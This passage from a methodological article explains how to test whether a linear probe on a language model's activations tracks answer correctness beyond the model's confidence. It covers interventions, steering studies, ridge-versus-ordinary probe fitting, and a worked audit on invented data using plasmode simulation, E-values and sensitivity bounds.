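| Make an equally large change in a random direction | Little change | Little change | Little change |

The first two rows are enough to tell the three cases apart if each change affects only one thing. The third row helps when the researcher suspects that the probe tracks either the property or confidence, but not both. The two predictions then have opposite signs, so a weak intervention can't be mistaken for support. The random change shows how much the probe's score moves in response to an arbitrary disturbance.

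If the property is correctness, "tracks the property" has to mean that the probe tracks some state of the model that represents correctness. An election can make an answer naming a country's president wrong without changing the model's activations for that answer, so the output of any probe on those activations would not change either.

Researchers have to change confidence before the layer that the probe reads. Adding a vector v to the activations at the probe's own layer changes its score, before the sigmoid, by exactly w·v, where w is the probe's weight vector. Researchers can calculate this without running the model. If they change an earlier layer or the prompt instead, the model computes how that change affects the activations the probe reads.

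Most real interventions change both confidence and the property, but a researcher can separate the two effects on the probe by comparing interventions that change them in different proportions. Suppose one intervention raises confidence by 1 unit and the property by 0.2, and the probe score rises by 0.50. Another raises confidence by 0.1 and the property by 1, and the probe score rises by 0.54. If the effects are additive, the probe score rises by 0.40 per unit of confidence and 0.50 per unit of the property. The researcher still has to measure how much confidence changed. Random errors in the confidence score matter less here than in binning because they average out over many items, but an intervention that changes the confidence score without changing internal confidence would make the calculation wrong.

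### What happens when researchers change confidence

One way to change a model's confidence is to switch off entropy neurons, which lie in the last layer and adjust how widely the model spreads its output probabilities. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) switched off three of them in GPT-2 Medium, which lowered output entropy by over 3% but changed the loss by only 0.1%. *INTRYGUE* (2026) switched off 30 and found that entropy fell consistently, while switching off random neurons had almost no effect.

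This does not work for the first row of the table when the probe is on a middle layer, because the probe takes its activations before the entropy neurons act. For a fixed text, the probe's score cannot change, even if it tracks only confidence. Entropy neurons also affect more than confidence. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) found that removing them made models more likely to take an answer from the prompt instead of from memory.

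In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) changed stated confidence at an earlier stage. They asked each question with eleven prompts that called for different levels of confidence, then averaged the difference in activations between high- and low-confidence replies to the same question. Adding the resulting vector raised Llama-3.1-8B's average stated confidence on one quiz from 48% to 88%, and subtracting it lowered the average to 18%. In those runs, the model only rated its confidence. When it also had to answer the question in the same reply, stronger steering reduced its accuracy as well as changing its confidence.

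Miao and Ungar also trained one probe for accuracy and another for stated confidence, and found that the probes' weight vectors were almost perpendicular (cosine below 0.04). They infer that the model probably keeps the two kinds of information in separate subspaces. But perpendicular probes can still have correlated scores if the activations they use vary together, as h₁ and h₂ do in the earlier example. The correlation between the two probes' scores on real answers would be more informative than the angle.

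*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* steered Gemma 4 along a direction specific to stated confidence, which changed how often the model later withheld its answer. Measuring a later decision like this is a good way to check that an intervention has changed more than the wording of a reply. A researcher could also record the output of a frozen correctness probe in the same runs.

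*Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?* (Patel, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes close to the intervention that the first row requires. The study used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features were more active both when Llama-3.1-8B was uncertain and when it was wrong. Suppressing 55 of these reduced output entropy from 0.824 to 0.205, while accuracy rose only from 61.9% to 63.0%. If the suppression also raised internal confidence, the scores of a frozen correctness probe that tracked only confidence should rise sharply, even though accuracy barely rose. The study measured accuracy and entropy but not probe scores, so this prediction is untested.

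Patel and colleagues also found a second group of features that were more active on confident wrong answers than on confident right ones, but not significantly more active on uncertain right answers than on confident right ones. These features predicted correctness at close to chance, whereas three features linked to both uncertainty and error reached an AUROC of 0.787, just below the 0.805 of output entropy. This fits the idea that much of what predicts correctness inside a model is confidence. However, the study defined "confident" as the quarter of answers with the lowest entropy. Confidence still varies within that quarter, so some features that seem specific to errors may reflect residual confounding.

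*Not One Belief* did follow a frozen correctness probe, although it changed the conversation instead of the activations. It trained the probe on a model's first answers, then had the user ask the model to answer again. On held-out questions that Qwen2.5-7B answered wrongly both times, the probe's score rose by an average of 0.32 (interval 0.26 to 0.39). The score should not have changed if the probe tracked only correctness, because the answers were still wrong.

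Whether the probe was tracking confidence is less clear. Across all questions, the answer's token probability rose after the user asked again, but the model's stated confidence fell. For answers that stayed wrong, changes in the probe score had little relation to changes in token probability. The probe may also work less well on second answers, which would raise the scores of wrong answers and lower those of right ones. The result held on unseen questions for Llama-3-8B but not for four other models.

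### Probes along directions the model does not use

Researchers often test a probe by steering the model along the probe's own direction. If the output doesn't change as expected, as when Kirin tried seven ways of steering with a correctness probe, the fault may lie in how the probe was fitted. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, derive the reason for probes fitted by linear regression. Along each principal component, one of the uncorrelated directions in which activations vary, the probe's weight is

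weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

where n is the number of examples and λ is the penalty that ridge regression puts on large weights. Ordinary regression has λ = 0, so a tiny covariance can produce a large weight if the variance is tinier still.

Suppose one component has a variance of 4 and a covariance of 0.4 with the target, and another has a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001. Ordinary regression gives them weights of 0.1 and 10. Adding a penalty of λ/n = 0.01 hardly changes the first weight but reduces the second about a hundredfold, to about 0.1.

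Emneby and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B with the birth years of 8,000 people. In the model's activations for one person, they replaced the component along a probe's direction with the value for someone born in another decade. If the model used that direction, its prediction should have moved towards the second person's decade. They compared two regression probes with a direction trained to change the output.

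| Direction | Error in reading birth year | Error in predicted decade after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.07 | 13.7 |
| Ridge regression | 0.25 | 7.1 |
| Trained to change the output | 0.69 | 6.4 |

Swapping with the probe that read birth years best had no effect on the prediction, as the error was 13.7 with or without the swap. This probe read new examples less accurately than the ridge probe, so ordinary validation would have revealed the problem. But in a small transformer trained on an artificial sequence, the ordinary probe was ten times more accurate than the ridge probe even on held-out data, and steering with it had almost no effect. Emneby and colleagues therefore recommend choosing λ by the effect of the intervention. They tested only one large model, and their theory covers regression on numeric targets, whereas most correctness probes use logistic regression.

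Large weights on components that vary little can also make a frozen probe's score misleading. The second component in the example has a standard deviation of 0.01, so it normally moves the ordinary probe's score by about 0.1. An intervention that accidentally shifts the component by 0.1, ten times its usual variation, moves the score by 1. The probe would seem to respond strongly to confidence when it was responding to activations that never occur naturally. Swapping in values from real examples, as Emneby and colleagues did, keeps each value within its usual range, although the combination of values may still be unusual.

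A probe may also track truth accurately along a direction that has no effect on the model's answers. Showing that the model relies on a truth signal therefore requires evidence that changing the signal changes what the model does. Cho and colleagues have some evidence of this. When they steered a model along their correctness direction, its share of right answers on TruthfulQA changed by 9.1 percentage points between the two extremes of steering, compared with −0.8 points for a random direction.

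An effect specific to one direction can still have more than one explanation. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) erased a direction linked to reasoning failures in a model that answered medical questions. Accuracy on 300 questions fell by 3.9 points, while erasing any of ten random directions lowered it by at most 2.0 points. According to the paper, this result is equally consistent with two explanations: the model needs that direction to reason correctly, or the direction merely overlaps with others that the model needs.

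## Putting the tests together: a worked audit

The following audit uses invented data. A language model answers 4,000 factual questions, five on each of 800 subjects. A researcher trains a linear probe on questions about other subjects to predict whether the model's answers are correct. The probe score P correlates 0.50 with correctness Y. The confidence score C, the log-odds of the top token, correlates 0.70 with P and 0.45 with Y. Within five equal-sized bins of C, the correlation between P and Y is still 0.32. The researcher wants to claim that the probe tracks correctness beyond the model's confidence.

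The audit has eight steps. The cheap ones come first, since a bad result there can make the expensive ones unnecessary.

| Step | What the researcher does | What stops the audit or weakens the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the claim | Choose between added prediction, something beyond confidence, and the named property | No possible result would count against the claim: stop and rewrite it |
| 2. Draw the diagram | Put in internal confidence, C, P, Y and other suspects | The property may itself determine confidence: a null result after adjustment will not refute the claim |
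| 3. Fix the plan | Choose confidence scores, covariates, data splits and the smallest effect that counts | Choices made after seeing test results: treat the findings as exploratory |
| 4. Adjust continuously | Replace bins with a regression on C | The association falls below the smallest effect: stop, with no support for the claim |
| 5. Estimate reliability | Compare it with the tipping reliability | It is no higher: confidence could explain everything, so the claim rests on steps 6 and 7 |
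| 6. Run negative controls | Repeat the analysis with a label that shares the link to confidence | The control does as well as correctness: the evidence for the claim fails |
| 7. Test on separated data | Use items where confidence does not predict correctness | The probe is at chance: the evidence for the claim fails |
| 8. Intervene if necessary | Change confidence and hold the property fixed | The probe score follows confidence: drop any claim that the probe reads only the property |

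### The claim and the plan

The researcher is making the middle claim of the three, that P reflects something other than internal confidence U. An engineer who needs only added predictive power could stop after step 4 and compare predictions on held-out subjects.

The diagram now needs question difficulty and topic, which may affect both P and Y, and familiar wording, which may raise both C and P. The researcher then has to decide which of these to adjust for. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* (Inoue, Sakamaki and colleagues, 2025) recommends adjusting for variables that precede the exposure and affect the exposure, the outcome or both, and for proxies of unmeasured common causes. The exception is variables that affect only the exposure, because adjusting for them can amplify the remaining confounding. For a probe, the prompt's formatting could be such a variable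 if it shifts the activations but not the accuracy. If its influence were removed, confidence would account for a larger share of the variation in P.

Researchers often drop a covariate if adjusting for it changes the estimate by less than 10%. Lee and Burstyn warn that a true confounder can fail this test when it is poorly measured. The researcher in this audit adjusts for question difficulty regardless of how much it changes the estimate, and measures difficulty by how often other models answer the question incorrectly.

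The plan also sets the smallest effect that counts, a partial correlation of 0.10 after correction for measurement error. The negative control supports the claim only if its effect is weaker than the main result and the interval for the difference excludes zero.

### Errors that imitate a residual signal

Some errors would make the probe look better at every later step, so the plan has to rule them out.

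The most common problem is leakage between related items. If questions about one subject appear in both the training and test data, the probe can learn that the model is usually right about that subject, for example volcanoes. Suppose a random split would have raised the correlation between P and Y from 0.50 to 0.56 and left the other two correlations unchanged. The partial correlation would have risen from 0.29 to 0.38, and adjusting for confidence would not have revealed the cause. Splitting by subject prevents this. Paraphrases of a question, and multiple answers to it, also have to be kept on the same side of the split.

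Choosing the probe's layer on the test data also inflates its AUROC. With 400 test answers, half of them right, a useless probe's AUROC has a standard deviation of 0.029, and the best of 32 independent useless probes would score about 0.56. The real inflation is smaller because neighbouring layers resemble each other, but the researcher can avoid it by choosing the layer on subjects that are not in the test data.

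Intervals can also be too narrow. Results for the five questions on a subject tend to be similar, so 4,000 questions contain less information than 4,000 unrelated ones. If the questions' contributions to the estimate correlate 0.25 within a subject, the variance of the estimate doubles (1 + 4 × 0.25 = 2). The standard error of a correlation near zero then rises from 0.016 to 0.022, as if there were only 2,000 questions. Resampling whole subjects instead of single questions gives an interval that accounts for the correlation within subjects.

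Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, measured how much such mistakes matter. They study probes that detect, for example, whether a text refers to a man or a woman. They ran their whole procedure on random noise, so any positive result was false. The procedure splits the same data in five random ways. Treating the five results as independent gave false positives in 22% to 37% of runs, at a nominal rate of 5%. Treating them as one result still gave 7% to 11%, because cross-validation makes the scores depend on one another's training labels. Widening the null distribution by a factor of 1.4 brought the rate below 5%, except in a test with deliberately duplicated sentences.

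They also counted false positives in sets of 24 tests, about as many as a researcher might run across several models and layers. Without the wider null distribution or a correction for multiple tests, 83% to 95% of sets had at least one false positive.

Like random labels, though, pure noise cannot expose confounding by confidence.

### Adjustment and reliability

Replacing the five bins with a regression on C lowers the partial correlation from 0.32 to 0.29. The new correlation is 13 standard errors from zero, even after allowing for subjects, so the audit continues past step 4.

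The tipping reliability, the value at which confidence alone would explain the association, is 0.70 × 0.45/0.50 = 0.63. Its 95% interval is about 0.58 to 0.68.

To estimate the actual reliability, the researcher computes a second confidence score, semantic entropy with its sign reversed. It correlates 0.75 with the first score, and its correlations with P and Y are also close to 0.70 and 0.45, as expected if the two scores are equally reliable. If their errors are independent, each score has a reliability of 0.75. The corrected partial correlation is then 0.16, with an interval of about 0.10 to 0.22 if we take the reliability as known. That is only just above the smallest effect in the plan.

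With 4,000 questions, the sampling error in the 0.75 reliability estimate is small. The greater danger is that the two scores share an error, such as familiarity with the subject. A shared error that made up 12% of each score's variance would lower the true reliability to 0.63. If the reliability were 0.60, the corrected partial correlation would be −0.07, so none of the signal would remain.

### A simulated null

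The correction formula assumes linear relationships, but real confidence scores cluster near certainty, so the final comparison uses a simulated null instead of the formula. The researcher keeps the real probe and confidence scores, generates labels that depend only on internal confidence, and measures how large a residual the original analysis produces.

Epidemiologists call this a plasmode simulation, which combines real data with an artificial part whose truth is known. *Statistical Plasmode Simulations* (Schreck, Saadati and colleagues, 2023) traces the word to a 1967 paper by Cattell and Jaspers and describes two stages, first resampling the covariates from a real dataset and then generating outcomes from a chosen model. *How Effective Are Machine Learning and Doubly Robust Estimators* (2025) uses the method to study residual confounding. It keeps people's real covariates and obesity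 status, but generates their diabetes status so that obesity has no effect on it (a true odds ratio of 1). It does this in 500 simulated datasets of 3,000 people.

For a probe, the main difficulty is that nobody observes internal confidence. The researcher has to draw plausible values of it for an assumed reliability L:

1. Scale P and C to mean 0 and variance 1, and let r be the correlation between them.
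2. For each question, draw U = b₁C + b₂P + noise, where b₁ = (L − r²)/[√L(1 − r²)] and b₂ = r(1 − L)/[√L(1 − r²)]. The noise is random and brings the variance of U to 1.
3. Make each answer right or wrong at random, with a probability that rises with U. Choose the curve so that the simulated labels match the real accuracy and the real correlation between C and Y.
4. Run the original analysis on the simulated labels, with the same bins, covariates and exclusions, and record the residual correlation.
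5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a thousand times and find where the real residual falls among the results.

With L = 0.75, the second step gives U = 0.59C + 0.40P plus noise with a variance of 0.17. The formula must include P because, if the probe picks up internal confidence, its score contains information about U that C lacks. Without P, the labels would depend on C alone, and the simulated residuals would centre on 0.05, the confounding left by bin width alone. Almost any probe would then seem to pass.

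The five-bin analysis gave a residual of 0.32 on the real labels. The next table shows the approximate centre of the simulated results for the same analysis.

| Assumed reliability of C | Centre of simulated residuals, five bins | Corrected partial correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 0.63 | 0.32 | 0 |
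| 0.6 | 0.36 | −0.07 |

At a reliability of 0.75, confidence alone typically produces a residual of 0.20. The simulated results have a standard deviation of about 0.022 if the simulated labels also cluster by subject, so the real residual of 0.32 is more than five standard deviations above 0.20. None of the 1,000 simulations reached 0.32, so the p-value is 1/1,001, or about 0.001. If the reliability is below about 0.67, the real result is no longer unusual compared with the simulations. A paper should therefore report the simulated null for a range of reliabilities, because the assumed reliability matters most and a single p-value doesn't show its effect.

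Keeping the real probe scores is sound here but not in every analysis. *A cautionary note for plasmode simulation studies* (Shaw, Gruber and colleagues, 2025) compared simulations that kept each patient's real treatment with simulations that generated a new one. For a rare outcome, a correct regression of outcome on treatment and covariates had almost no bias either way. A method that weights patients by their probability of treatment seemed to have a bias of 9.4% with real treatments and 0.05% with new ones. When real treatments are kept, a patient with given covariates always reappears with the same treatment, so the simulated data never pair that patient with the alternative. A researcher who weights or matches answers using a model of the probe score should probably simulate new probe scores as well.

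A simulated null is also limited by its dataset because plasmode data, as Schreck and colleagues point out, cannot go beyond the sample at hand. A null built on trivia questions is therefore little evidence about legal questions.

The researcher can use the same simulation to measure power by adding a known signal to the labels, such as a true partial correlation of 0.10, and counting how often the analysis detects it. Negative controls are sometimes poor at detecting biases that hide effects, and Bots and colleagues suggest such positive controls for those biases.

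### Two ways the audit could continue

The audit now depends on whether 0.75 is a fair estimate of the reliability. Negative controls and separated data can test the claim without that estimate.

The negative control is again whether the model repeats its answer to a reworded question. Suppose repetition has a correlation of 0.45 with C, as correctness does.

For the separated data, the researcher pairs two questions on each subject, one about a fact that the model gets right and one about a misconception that it gets wrong. The researcher chooses the questions from published lists without looking at confidence scores. The right and wrong answers turn out to have equal average confidence on both scores. Random errors cancel in these averages, so average internal confidence should also be about equal.

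| Test | Confidence-only probe | Results that support the claim | Results that do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted correlation with correctness | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Adjusted correlation with repetition | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Pairs where the right answer has the higher probe score | 50% | 58% (55% to 61%) | 51% (48% to 54%) |

In the supporting results, the probe predicts correctness much better than repetition. Confidence would also produce the 0.16 if the reliability of C were 0.75, so the control agrees with the estimate from the two scores. The pairs show a small advantage where confidence should give none. Together, these results support the claim that the probe tracks something related to correctness beyond confidence.

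In the other results, the probe predicts repetition about as well as correctness, which suggests a reliability close to 0.63. The two confidence scores probably share an error after all. The probe performs at chance on the pairs, and the interval excludes the 58% seen in the supporting case. The researcher should write that the findings are consistent with a probe that tracks only confidence.

That conclusion needs a large enough test. With 50 pairs instead of 800, the interval around 51% would run from 37% to 65%. Hai and Li recommend calling such a result underpowered rather than treating it as evidence that the signal is absent. In their experiments, probes on the same models scored 1.00 when every sentence mentioned a demographic group but only 0.67 to 0.73 when 30% did.

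The two tests can also disagree. If the control is weak but the probe scores at chance on the pairs, the original signal may have come from differences between subjects, which the pairs hold fixed. If familiar wording inflates the confidence scores of misconceptions, the model's internal confidence in them is lower than those scores, and a probe that tracks only confidence would beat chance on the pairs. A researcher with mixed results should use the weaker wording until another set of items resolves the disagreement.

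The middle claim does not require an intervention, but a claim that the probe reads correctness would. Even the supporting results give reason to expect the correctness claim to fail. At a reliability of 0.75, internal confidence accounts for 0.70²/0.75 = 65% of the variance in the probe score, so raising the model's confidence in a wrong answer would probably raise the score substantially.

### Confounders that nobody measured

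Topic, difficulty or a variable the researcher never considered could still explain what remains. Sensitivity analysis calculates how strong such a variable would have to be to do so. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) describes the classic case. In the 1950s, the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that a gene might cause both smoking and lung cancer. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues replied in 1959 that such a gene would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers to explain the association.

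Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding's E-value generalises this argument. It is the smallest risk ratio that a hidden confounder would need with both the exposure and the outcome, beyond the measured covariates, to explain the whole association. For an observed risk ratio RR above 1,

E = RR + √[RR × (RR − 1)]

Suppose that, after adjustment for C, the model is right on 70% of answers with above-median probe scores and 50% of the rest. The risk ratio is 1.40 and the E-value is 2.15. The lower end of the risk ratio's interval is 1.30, which gives an E-value of 1.92.

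The E-value suits rare diseases better than common labels such as correctness. If the researcher counts wrong answers instead of right ones on the same data, the risk ratio becomes 0.50/0.30 = 1.67 and the E-value 2.72. Logistic regression gives an odds ratio of 2.33, and putting that directly into the formula gives an E-value of 4.10. For outcomes this common, Inoue and colleagues first take the square root of the odds ratio, which gives 2.43. The split at the median is also arbitrary.

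VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, accept that people can misuse the measure. No cut-off separates large E-values from small ones, and even a large one is weak evidence when several important confounders are unmeasured. Researchers may also report E-values only when they support their conclusions. They discuss a review of 87 articles, 33 of which gave the E-value for the estimate but not for the limit of its confidence interval. VanderWeele and Mathur ask researchers to report both, name likely confounders, and compare the E-value with the associations of measured covariates.

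A bound based on partial R² fits correlations better, because it needs no split and gives the same answer for right and wrong labels. Carlos Cinelli and Chad Hazlett introduced it in 2020. Strezhnev (2026), in *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment*, sets out the formula. Let R²ₚ be the share of the remaining variance in the probe score that a hidden confounder explains, and R²ᵧ its share for correctness, after taking the probe score into account as well. If the partial correlation is r, the confounder could remove this fraction of the association:

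√[R²ᵧ × R²ₚ/(1 − R²ₚ)] / f, where f² = r²/(1 − r²)

The robustness value is the share of residual variance that a confounder would have to explain in both variables, with the same share in each, to reduce their partial correlation to zero. It equals ½[√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²], where f² = r²/(1 − r²) and r is the partial correlation. For the audit's partial correlation of 0.29, the robustness value is 26%, which seems reassuring.

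The robustness value should not reassure anyone about confidence, because internal confidence is far from equally related to the probe score and correctness. If the reliability of C were 0.63, internal confidence would explain 56% of the remaining variance in the probe score but only 7% of the remaining variance in correctness. Together these would remove the association, even though 7% is far below the robustness value. For other confounders, the corrected partial correlation of 0.16 is a better starting point, with a robustness value of 15%.

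These percentages are easier to interpret when compared with the strength of measured covariates. In a study of low income and mortality, Inoue and colleagues found a robustness value of only 7.6%, yet a confounder three times as strong as sex would not have removed the association. In the audit, suppose measured difficulty explains 10% of the remaining variance in the probe score and 6% in correctness, and the partial correlation after adjusting for difficulty is 0.16. A hidden variable as strong as difficulty could remove about half of that association, and one twice as strong, explaining 20% and 12%, could remove all of it.

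The comparison with measured covariates is also open to objection. *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters* (2025) points out that there are many ways to define the relative importance of observed and hidden variables, each leading to a different robustness check, and that the result depends on which covariates the researcher happened to observe. *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias when the Controls are Endogenous* (2022) gives an example where the reader's choice of cut-off largely determined whether a finding counted as robust.

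Clustering also affects how robust a result looks. If a probe reads the question before the model answers, and the researcher samples ten answers per question, all ten share one probe score. A confounder therefore has to vary between questions, and it cannot explain why the model gets the same question right once and wrong the next time. If the researcher analyses single answers without accounting for this limit, the result looks more fragile than it is. Strezhnev reanalysed a study of rising sea levels and support for climate policy, where exposure varied by county and attitudes by person. Only 32% of the remaining variation in attitudes was between counties, and correcting for this raised the robustness value from 7.4% to 12.7%.

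### Wording that the evidence permits

Each row of the table assumes the evidence in the rows above it, along with clean data splits and intervals that allow for clustering.

| Evidence | Permitted wording |
|---|---|
| P improves held-out prediction beyond C | "The probe adds to this confidence score on this dataset" |
| The gain remains after continuous adjustment for several confidence scores, length and difficulty | "The probe adds to these measures combined on this dataset" |
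| The residual exceeds the simulated null at the estimated reliability | "Confidence is unlikely to explain the whole association if the score's reliability is at least 0.67" (or whatever the limit is) |
| The negative control is clearly weaker, and the probe beats chance on separated data | "On these kinds of question, the probe tracks something related to correctness beyond the model's confidence" |
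| The probe also passes tests against other confounders on kinds of data absent from training, and its score follows the property and not confidence under intervention | "In this model and these settings, the probe reads the named property" |

The supporting results in the audit reach the fourth row. The other results stop at the second row because the third depends on a reliability estimate that the control undermines.

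A reviewer can check most of this with a few questions:

- Which claim does the evidence address, and does the title or abstract make a stronger one?
- How many answers are in each confidence bin, and what remains after continuous adjustment?
- What is the tipping reliability, and what evidence suggests that the score's real reliability is higher?
- Did related questions stay on the same side of the split, and which data determined the layer?
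- Do the intervals treat the question or the subject as the unit?
- Is the negative control as closely related to confidence as correctness is?
- How many confident errors are in the test data, and how well does the probe rank them?
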